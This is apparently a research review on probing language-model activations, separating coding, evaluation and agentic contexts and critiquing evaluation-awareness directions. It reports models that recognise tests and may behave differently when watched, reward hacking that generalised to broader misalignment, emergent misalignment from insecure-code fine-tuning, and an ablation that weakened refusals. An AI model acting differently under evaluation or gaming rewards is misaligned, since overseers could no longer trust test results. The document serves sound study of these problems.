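# Separating coding, evaluation and agentic contexts in language model activations

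## Why might a direction found for coding encode something else?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write software. This second stage, called post-training, usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Software suits this method because a computer can check code by running it.

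Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models often become very task-focused in coding contexts. Google's Gemini 3, for example, kept analysing code whose comments suggested that the user was in distress. Such cases suggest that training on code may give a model a distinct coding mode. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, can look for this mode by searching a model's internal numbers for a pattern that marks coding.

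In reinforcement learning, a test suite scores coding tasks, and the model usually works on them through tools over many steps. A direction that separates these tasks from ordinary chat could therefore encode programming, being evaluated, acting as an agent, or some mixture. Evaluation and agency are confounds here, meaning that they vary together with coding, so any of the three could explain the result.

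### One coding episode

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. Each task starts from a snapshot of a real Python project and an issue, which is a bug report filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. One task comes from DeepChem, a machine-learning library for chemistry. A user had removed one row from a ten-row dataset, but the function for reading the dataset's size still returned ten. The developers fixed this by adding one line to one file.

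The model receives a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task) and the issue. It writes some reasoning and one command, a sandboxed computer runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. The commands include ordinary shell tools, an editor that replaces a range of lines, search functions, and "submit", which ends the episode. After the episode ends, a separate program runs the grading test, which the model has not seen. For the DeepChem task, this test builds a ten-row dataset, drops a row and checks that the reported size is nine. The attempt earns 1 if the final patch passes and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty that grows once the attempt runs past ten steps. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten attempts per task and reinforced those that scored above their group's average. This training and an earlier round of fine-tuning on successful attempts raised the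 share of issues the model solved on its first try from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues.

| Part of the episode | Coding | Evaluation | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python repository and bug report | yes | | |
| Shell and editor, with output after every command | | | yes |
| Running the project's existing tests | yes | partly | yes |
| "Submit" command | | yes | yes |
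| Unseen test and 1-or-0 reward | | yes | |

The system prompt mixes the three contexts as well. It first describes the model as an "autonomous programming agent", and later forbids changes to the existing tests because they would cause an error in "the system that evaluates your performance". Every episode starts with these instructions, so any coding activations recorded from this training set come from prompts that also mention evaluation and list tools.

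The model never sees the reward during an episode. The reward affects it only afterwards, through the change in the weights. If something in the activations reflects being scored, it must come from the wording of the prompt or from an association learned in earlier training. Some pipelines do show the model that an attempt failed. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restores the repository after a failed attempt and starts a second one with the rejected patch and the test output in the prompt.

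Most of this is standard practice. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a shell, a file editor and a submit command, and gives a reward of 1 only if the patch passes every test, including those that reproduce the bug and those that check existing behaviour. It also disables the commands for viewing the project's history, because the agent could use them to find the real fix. A working programmer would find that restriction strange, so it is a further cue that the task is a test.

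Some training separates coding from tool use. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to repair software in a single response, with the relevant files in the prompt, no tools and no test run. The reward was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1, with −1 for a malformed answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines this kind of agentless training with agentic training of up to 200 turns per task. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) pairs test-verified software tasks with separate environments for general tool use, so tool use also occurs without a software-repair task. Reinforcement learning always involves scoring, because the optimizer needs a reward. Examples of unscored coding therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as ordinary users' requests.

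### Activations, directions and probes

For every token a model processes, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation. Researchers usually measure activations in the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. In the two models studied in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), the residual stream at one token is a vector h of 2,048 numbers.

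Much interpretability research starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction (or a small set of directions) in this space, so that moving along the direction means more or less of the concept. The simplest recipe for finding one is the difference in means, which Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, write as

d = mean(h in condition A) − mean(h in condition B),

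usually rescaled to length 1. To look for coding, a researcher would take coding episodes as condition A and ordinary conversations as condition B.

A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in h and comparing it with a threshold. Silva and colleagues trained such probes on activations from working coding agents to predict whether the program passed its tests at that moment. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best probe for passing the tests scored 0.83, and probes retrained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

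Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues put the chance level at about 0.02 for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found strong agreement in *The Assistant Axis*, where they used two methods to find a direction for how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. The cosine similarity between the two results was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they tested.

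Probes and cosines only measure activations, whereas steering changes them by adding a multiple of a direction to h while the model writes. Galeone and colleagues worked with Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model that always wrapped its JSON output (a structured data format) in code-block markers. Adding one direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer, and none of 100 random directions had that effect. Ablation instead subtracts h's component along the direction. The background section of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a well-known case from 2024, in which ablating a single direction made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests while preserving their general capabilities.

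Being able to tell two kinds of prompt apart from a model's activations doesn't guarantee control over its behaviour. Galeone and colleagues also asked Gemma about real and invented places. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet adding the difference-in-means direction to the activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. They concluded that the direction had captured differences in prompt structure rather than the mechanism behind the behaviour. This is why *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept can be decoded and whether the model relies on it, and cites earlier work that removed a decoded direction and measured how the model's performance changed.

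### The sum of three effects

A little algebra makes the problem with a coding contrast exact. Suppose that an activation is a baseline plus one contribution for each context that is present:

h = b + C·c + E·e + A·a + noise.

Here C, E and A equal 1 when the coding, evaluation or agentic context is present and 0 when it is absent, and c, e and a are the vectors that the three contexts add. An episode like the DeepChem one has all three contexts, so its average activation is b + c + e + a. A casual conversation has none, and its average is b. Subtract, and the "coding direction" is

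d = c + e + a.

We cannot tell from these two sets of prompts how the sum divides, because any three vectors with the same total fit the data equally well. Collecting ten times as many episodes of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the total. To separate the three vectors, we can vary the contexts separately with crossed prompts, project a known evaluation or agentic direction out of d, or fit all the labels jointly. Later sections cover each method.

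As an invented example, suppose the three effects are perpendicular, with sizes 1 for coding, 2 for evaluation and 2 for agency. The contrast is then (1, 2, 2), which has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Its cosine with the true coding axis is 1/3, an angle of about 70 degrees, and coding accounts for one ninth of its squared length.

This vector can serve as a probe. Each prompt's score is its component along (1, 2, 2), and the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the two groups that produced the contrast.

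| Prompt | Coding, evaluation, agentic | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding episode from training | 1, 2, 2 | 3.00 | coding |
| Casual conversation | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | not coding |
| Graded travel booking through tools | 0, 2, 2 | 2.67 | coding |
| Graded coding question without tools | 1, 2, 0 | 1.67 | coding |
| Graded trivia quiz | 0, 2, 0 | 1.33 | not coding |
| Casual programming question | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | not coding |

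The researcher collected only the kinds of prompt in the first two rows, and the probe classifies those perfectly as long as the noise is small. On other prompts, it classifies a travel booking as coding and misses a programming question, which scores even lower than the trivia quiz. Shuffling the labels would not expose the error, because that control only shows that a probe has found a real signal in the activations. This probe has found one, but it comes mostly from the evaluation and agentic contexts.

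The mixture also affects interventions. Steering with (1, 2, 2) moves the activations twice as far along each of the evaluation and agentic axes as along the coding axis. A researcher who saw the model's behaviour change after such steering might well attribute to coding an effect of the other two components. Ablating the same direction from the casual programming question removes only one ninth of its coding component.

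Real effects need not be perpendicular, and overlap makes the contrast harder to interpret. If the effects keep the same sizes but each pair has a cosine of 0.5, the contrast's cosine with the coding axis rises from 0.33 to 0.73, although coding contributes the same vector as before. A high cosine with an independently found coding direction is therefore weak evidence that the contrast is mostly about coding. Effects also don't always simply add. A model might represent graded coding through tools as a special situation with its own contribution, which the contrast would also include.

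The clearest measurement of this problem in practice comes from image recognition. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a probe for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", on the activations of an image classifier. For each concept, they then trained a second probe whose only positive examples were the first probe's false positives, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had accepted. The second probes still classified new pictures with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probes, and the mean cosine between the two kinds was 0.62. Much of what the ordinary probes detected was evidently scenery that tends to accompany the concept. The figures do not carry over to language models, because the training sets were small (50 positive and 50 negative pictures) and the network was of a different type, but the failure is the same,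 and accuracy alone did little to reveal it.

A coding contrast may also capture differences other than coding, evaluation and agentic context. Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations keep a model in its default assistant character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature make it drift from that character. If the chat half of a contrast includes many conversations of the second kind, the resulting direction will partly measure assistant character.

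The model's training can also add other components to the direction. Murray and colleagues argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, each with incidental habits of wording and format, and that models learn those habits as cues. In one of their examples, GPT-5.1 responded to a plain list of suggestions for different kinds of weather with a Python program, apparently because the word "if" kept recurring. They also ran an automated search for prompts that elicit unnecessary code. Of the prompts it returned for Claude Opus 4.5, 32% did so, compared with 47% for the open model Tülu 3. These are not rates for everyday use, because the search was designed to find failures. Similarly, if coding, tools and grading mostly appeared together in training, the model may not have learned to represent them separately. The mixture would then be in the model as well as in the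 researcher's choice of prompts, and better prompts might reveal it but could not remove it.

### Two findings about behaviour

Separating these contexts matters because context has a large effect on what models do. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

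The added prompt mentioned code, imposed a rigid answer format and resembled the fine-tuning data, so any of these could explain what looks like a coding mode with a different character behind it. A template with a fixed slot for the answer also looks much like an automatically marked exercise. The agentic context is the least likely explanation, since neither the fine-tuning nor the questions involved tools. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that resemblance to the training data may matter more than code as such. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

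The second finding, from November 2025, is closer to the episodes described above. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking (collecting the reward without properly doing the task) during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models became misaligned more broadly, and the researchers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones.

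Agency may explain the difference, but some of the agentic tests also involved software, since they included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scenarios on any subject can also differ in how much they look like tests. And the safety training used chat, so the models may have improved only on whatever resembled it. Neither finding identifies which of the three contexts is responsible, and what a developer should do depends on which it is. If programming triggers the behaviour, adding code to the chat tests should bring it out. If tool use does, the developer has to check every agent, including those that book travel or answer email. If the trigger is the model's recognition that it is being tested, the tests would be measuring behaviour they helped cause.

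## What does an evaluation-awareness direction respond to?

A researcher needs a vector for evaluation to remove the evaluation component from a coding contrast. Several exist because safety researchers have been looking for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in deployment (ordinary use by real users), which would make the test results misleading. Some models mention in their written reasoning that a prompt looks like a test, but others may recognise one without mentioning it, so researchers try to detect the recognition from activations.

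Evaluation-awareness directions separate test prompts from ordinary ones on the data sets researchers have used to check them. Work published in 2026 suggests that much of this separation comes from the prompts' wording and layout.

### Three recipes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their simplest data set has 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with Yes and No as lettered options. They gave the model each question twice, once with the letter for Yes filled in as its answer and once with the letter for No, and recorded the activation at that letter. For each of the model's 80 layers, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for "deployment" answers from the mean for "testing" answers and rescaling the result to length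 1. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of the direction with the activation at every token and averaged the results.

They chose the best layer using 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), each labelled as testing or deployment. At layer 23 the AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They also built directions from other sets of questions. One set consisted of plain factual statements, each followed by a question about whether it was true, and never mentioned testing. The direction from this set scored 0.795 on the same 400 prompts, almost as high as the direction built to detect evaluation.

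The second recipe uses framings, short pieces of text placed around a task to signal a context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs that Tim Hua and colleagues had written in 2025. In one pair, the deployment version opens with "You are talking to a real user:" and the evaluation version with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The direction at a given layer is

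v = (1/16) · Σ [h(deployment version of pair i) − h(evaluation version of pair i)],

again rescaled to length 1, where h is the activation at the last token. With this sign, a high score means that a prompt looks like deployment.

The third recipe, which Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem introduced in 2025, uses the model's own reasoning. It trains a probe to tell whether activations come from reasoning in which the model remarks that it may be in a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained six such probes, some on remarks about why someone was asking and others on remarks that the prompt resembled a test question. The labels at least come from something the model did unprompted, but the recipe can't use cases in which the model recognized a test without mentioning it, and those cases matter most.

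### One direction in six models

Heidari and colleagues applied the 16 pairs to six open-weight models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested how well the direction distinguished between 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in every model.

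Each pair keeps style and content fixed and changes only the words about evaluation, so the authors think it unlikely that surface features dominate the direction. But the MASK and WildChat texts used for scoring also differ in topic, style and length, as the authors acknowledge, and any of these could produce the score, even for a direction made from carefully matched sentences. When the score was averaged over all tokens, Nemotron's middle and late layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means they separated the two sets the wrong way round. The orientation that suited school mathematics and trivia questions had reversed on MASK. This is a reason to doubt that the direction represents evaluation in general, since such a direction should put all three benchmarks on the same side.

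They then compared the probe's scores with signs of evaluation awareness in the models' outputs. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated every output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs received a 0. Across prompts, the absolute rank correlation between the probe's score and the rating was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest absolute correlation across layers was lower than the highest for random directions.

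The paper concludes that representation and verbalization are different signals, but its data support this only weakly. Only 5 of Nemotron's 3,000 outputs showed any sign of awareness, so there was very little verbalization to predict. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, which narrows the range of probe scores. The results give firmer support for not using this direction to predict which prompts will draw a remark about testing. Adding the direction to the activations did produce more such remarks, and a later section discusses this kind of evidence.

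Olmo 3's developers released the model at several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could extract the direction at each one. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) changed the direction noticeably. Its cosine with the pretrained model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. The later stages, preference optimization and training for reasoning, hardly changed it, and the cosines among the three post-trained versions were at least 0.998. Late training could still create a new evaluation mode, because the direction comes from sixteen pairs of sentences about who is talking to the model. A model could learn to recognise scored coding episodes without changing how it represents those sentences.

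### Test or test format?

Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with lettered options or a compact word problem, while real requests are longer and less structured. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context (evaluation or deployment) from format (benchmark or casual) with a small factorial design that included all four combinations.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
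|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice or word problems, with instructions to keep the original task and not to mention any evaluation. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the casual chats, since the benchmark questions had been about twice as long. The probes were logistic regressions (linear classifiers fitted to labelled examples) on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

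One set of probes was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual chats, and a second set was trained on all four cells. The figures below are the share of prompts that each set classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Casual chats | Rewritten chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

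The usual probe followed format almost perfectly, and the results were nearly the same at other layers. Tone made no difference. When DeepSeek rewrote the chats in academic prose without options or templates, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. In an early version, some rewrites included a filled-in answer, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Removing these raised the figure to 94–95%, so the answers had been reducing the measured effect of format.

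The drop to 7.2% could mean that the probe learned context once training broke the link between format and context, as Devbunova concludes, or that it learned to distinguish the sources of the prompts. In the notation of the previous section, let e be the effect of an evaluation context, f the effect of benchmark format, and s whatever else distinguishes the evaluation sources from ShareGPT. The usual contrast measures e + f + s. Averaging over both formats cancels f and leaves e + s. The design cannot separate e from s because every evaluation prompt came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every deployment prompt began in ShareGPT. A probe that only recognised material from ShareGPT would produce the second row of the table without representing evaluation. The test could not rule this out because its prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts.

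The MuTual figure makes this explanation more likely. The probe classified every MuTual prompt as evaluation, although each was only the opening line of a dialogue, cut off from its exercise, and gave a reader hardly any reason to suspect a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could have relied on length. Devbunova calls the MuTual cell an approximation. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as evaluation. This could be because harmful requests resemble what some real users ask, or because the probe had learned its training sources. Testing the probe on a source held out of training, or on prompts that differ only in a statement about grading, would help to decide between these explanations.

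The labels are also debatable. Devbunova counts a rewritten chat as deployment because a real user wrote the original, but the model's input is only a question with four lettered options, which a person would probably take for an exam. If evaluation awareness means what the model infers, 94.5% may not be an error rate. By the same standard, a probe that correctly classifies an exam-like question as deployment is detecting something other than an apparent test. The experiment shows that the usual probes depend on format, but not whether the model itself infers from format that it is being tested.

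### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

By mid-2026, two studies using the 203 yes-or-no questions had reached different results on how the score changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the score rose with size as a power law. It left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because small ones scored unusually high, and cited reports that benchmark material had leaked into Qwen's training data. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including Qwen. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion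 parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how far such results depend on the words that the researcher happens to choose. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment, crossed them to make 36 pairs, and wrapped exactly the same task text in each. Every pair gave a difference-in-means direction, which Noël scored on the 400 SAD prompts by the usual statistic,

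score = the largest value over all layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

For each pair, Noël then computed the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Set out by framing, they look like this:

| Evaluation framing | Private chat | Agent | API | IDE | Support | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
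| Oversight trial | −0.82 | +0.94 | −0.02 | +0.48 | +0.09 | +0.69 |
| Red team | −0.99 | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.74 | +0.41 | +0.56 |
| Benchmark | 0.00 | −0.67 | +0.67 | −0.99 | +0.08 | −0.54 |
| Certification | −0.94 | +0.25 | −0.53 | −0.80 | −0.62 | −0.26 |
| Rubric | −0.70 | +0.70 | +0.61 | +0.51 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| Leaderboard | −0.17 | +0.68 | −0.03 | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.89 |

In the first row, changing only the deployment framing reversed the scaling trend. The evaluation framing describes a trial in which human supervisors watch the session. Larger models scored lower when the deployment framing described a private chat with an ordinary person, and higher when it described an agent halfway through a job for a user. A researcher who used only one of these deployment framings would have reported a scaling law that the other contradicts.

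The framing in the agent column places the model partway through a multi-step task and states that there is no grader. Subtracting it from an evaluation framing that doesn't mention multi-step work gives a vector with a positive evaluation component and a negative agency component. The IDE (code editor) column probably does something similar with coding. The deployment half of a contrast can therefore introduce the contexts that a researcher wants to keep apart.

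Correlations over four points are easily extreme, an objection Noël addresses. If each correlation were pure noise, symmetric about zero, there would still be a 0.828 probability that every row contained both signs, so the mixture of signs proves little by itself. As a more informative check, Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and recomputed the slope against model size for all 36 pairs on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so the slopes reflect something stable about how these four models respond to each framing, though it may be a quirk of those models. On six sizes of Qwen3 the correlations ran from −0.622 to +0.999, and on four sizes of OLMo-2 from −0.843 to +0.995. Most were positive in both families, so the sign isn't arbitrary there, but even on OLMo-2, where 83% were positive, one choice of framing in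 six reverses it.

The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, though some of these shared one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance of the directions to a part common to all 36, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27 between two directions that share neither framing.

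Collecting more tasks would not help, since a single task already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the full one. A researcher who checked stability in the usual way, by resampling tasks, would see near-perfect agreement and miss that another wording gives a quite different vector. The framings do share something, though, since 0.27 is far above the near-zero cosine of unrelated vectors in a space with so many dimensions.

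### How many framings are enough?

To measure how much the framings distort comparisons between models, Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for cases such as exams marked by several examiners. Noël's analysis treats models as the students and framings as the examiners. If each examiner ranks the students differently, we can learn little about the students from one examiner's marks, however many answers each student writes.

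Of all the variance in the scores of the four Qwen2.5 models, 0.8% came from differences between the models. The reliability of a comparison that uses k framings and n blocks of scoring prompts is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80. The terms are:

- σ²_m, the variance between models once their scores are averaged over framings and prompts. This is what the researcher wants to measure.
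- σ²_mw, the interaction of model and framing (w stands for "wrapper", Noël's word for a framing pair). It is large when one framing favours one model and another framing favours a different one. Averaging over k framings divides it by k.
- σ²_mi, the interaction of model and scoring prompts, which shrinks as n grows.
- σ²_res, the variation that remains, which shrinks with both.

The formula leaves out the effect of a framing that raises every model's score by the same amount, because that effect doesn't change the ranking. It does affect an estimate of how aware a single model is, so such an estimate is even less reliable than the ranking.

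With one framing, as in current practice, Eρ² was 0.018, and adding scoring prompts could raise it only to 0.021. Since 1/0.021 − 1 is about 47, the interaction of model and framing must have been roughly 47 times as large as the variance between models. Adding framings helps much more, but even an unlimited number would have raised the reliability only to 0.541, because increasing the number of framings, k, does not reduce the error term for scoring prompts. That term is 1/0.541 − 1, or about 0.85, times σ²_m, whereas a reliability of 0.80 requires all the error terms together to total at most 0.25 σ²_m. Given the variance that Noël measured, no number of framings alone would achieve a reliability of 0.80.

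Noël's figure of about nine framings comes from replacing the measured σ²_m with a larger one. The four models' published AUROC scores span 0.102, while their averages over the 36 framings span only 0.023. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so using the published differences makes σ²_m about twenty times larger. This is charitable, because each published score came from a single set of contrastive questions, so some of the 0.102 is presumably the interaction of model and framing, which should count as error in the formula. A stricter version of the calculation, which treats the two halves of a framing pair separately, requires 56 evaluation framings.

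These numbers come from four models in one family, and the variance between models is hard to estimate from so few. On OLMo-2, the models accounted for 13.1% of the variance and one framing gave a reliability of 0.263. The formula required ten framings there, without any charitable assumption. Nine or ten framings is therefore a sensible minimum for a study that compares models, but a new family may need more.

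Besides the framing, researchers also choose how to implement the analysis. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis code that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. In a design that included the choice of version, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. Chaudhary and colleagues had already found that GPT-OSS-20B's score changed substantially when they tried other chat templates, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

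### What a meaningless direction scores

The 400 SAD prompts are a weak test because their testing half consists mostly of synthetic multiple-choice questions and their deployment half of real requests. Noël trained a classifier that used only which words each prompt contained, without a language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, and "write" and "me" indicated deployment. The comparison with a probe isn't quite fair, because this classifier was trained on SAD's labels and the probes were not. But the result shows that any direction related to multiple-choice format can score well on these prompts, which may also be why the direction from plain factual statements did so well for Nguyen and colleagues.

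A fair baseline is therefore the score of a direction with no meaning, measured in the same way. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the general idea in 2019 under the name of control tasks: give a probe random labels and see how much of its performance survives. For the yes-or-no questions, Noël kept the same prompts, layers and procedure and tossed a coin for each question. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two answers to question i, the control direction is

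d(s) = (1/n) · Σ s_i · (a_i − b_i), with each s_i equal to +1 or −1 at random.

The coin tosses decide which answer counts as "testing", so the average no longer has a consistent meaning.

These control directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. The range covers two prompt layouts because the released code contained both and did not record which one produced the results. No model's score exceeded its control by two standard deviations under both layouts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 under one layout and 0.203 under the other.

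The coding-agent probes described in the previous section fell to 0.50 when Silva and colleagues shuffled their labels. The floor is much higher here, partly because the statistic treats an AUROC of 0.4 the same as one of 0.6 and keeps only the best of several dozen layers. The two halves of SAD also differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little.

This also limits what we can learn from Heidari and colleagues' control, in which random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, so the signed scores of random directions average 0.5 on any data set. Their random scores also varied little, which is more reassuring. But they did not shuffle the labels of the 16 pairs, so we don't know how well a direction computed from a meaningless mixture of the same sentences would separate MASK from WildChat.

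Noël ran the same check on directions for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, and found a similar problem. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their shuffled control by two standard deviations. This may be partly because the refusal scores were already close to the maximum, which leaves little room above the control.

### Which results survive?

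Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result is more robust than Noël's other findings might suggest. Searching for the best layer inflates every score, and Noël estimated that this inflation made up about 30% of the typical published value. The inflation hardly grew with model size, however, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from +0.600 to +0.561. Larger models in that collection still tend to score higher, although size accounts for less than a third of the variation. The correction addresses only the search over layers. Noël did not run the shuffled-label control on those 15 models, and nobody has repeated the study with many framings, so the trend is established for only one set of questions and its cause is still unknown.

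Manek's main finding, that larger models carry the evaluation signal in earlier layers, held up less well. The curve of AUROC against depth is nearly flat at the top, so the location of its peak depends on small chance differences. When Noël resampled the prompts, the peak's location typically varied across 26% of a model's layers, and in one case across 83%. The shift to earlier layers may exist, but these data are not enough to establish it.

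The existing data also don't establish why small Qwen models scored so high. Contamination from leaked benchmark material would raise their scores under any framing. The small models beat the large ones under 18 of the 36 framings in Noël's design, which neither confirms contamination nor rules it out.

### A poor estimator or a missing concept?

The evidence against these directions concerns how researchers extract and score them. It doesn't show that models have no internal sense of being tested, and neither Noël nor Devbunova claims that it does. Finding out whether a model recognises tests requires evidence that doesn't depend on these directions.

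Some of that evidence comes from asking the model whether it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when questioned after an interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Asking changes the situation, though, because the question itself brings up testing.

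To get a label that avoids this problem, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can test methods on it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol, which then served as a label for each prompt.

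The symbol depended on what the system prompt said as well as on the format of the question. On HarmBench, the model produced it for 5.0% of prompts by default and for 94.3% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt stated the opposite, the rate dropped below 1% on every data set reported for that condition, including MMLU, where it had been 99.7%. The questions were the same each time, so a pure detector of multiple-choice layout could not have produced these changes.

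This is good evidence that a language model can track whether it is being evaluated, but this model was trained to do so. Donnelly and colleagues also used benchmark questions as examples of when to write the symbol and WildChat as examples of when not to, which may have made the model rely more on format. The result did not extend to tasks that involve tools. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 0.0% by default and only 6.3% when the model was told about the evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such tasks in the training data. The model organism therefore cannot yet serve as a reference for agentic coding.

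Because every prompt had a label, they could test the directions. They built ten probes on the original Qwen model and used them to predict, before the reasoning began, whether the trained model would produce the symbol. The four contrastive directions, including the one from Hua's 16 pairs, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four data sets. The best probe trained on reasoning reached 0.661. It did well on WildChat (0.794) but was near chance on two of the other data sets.

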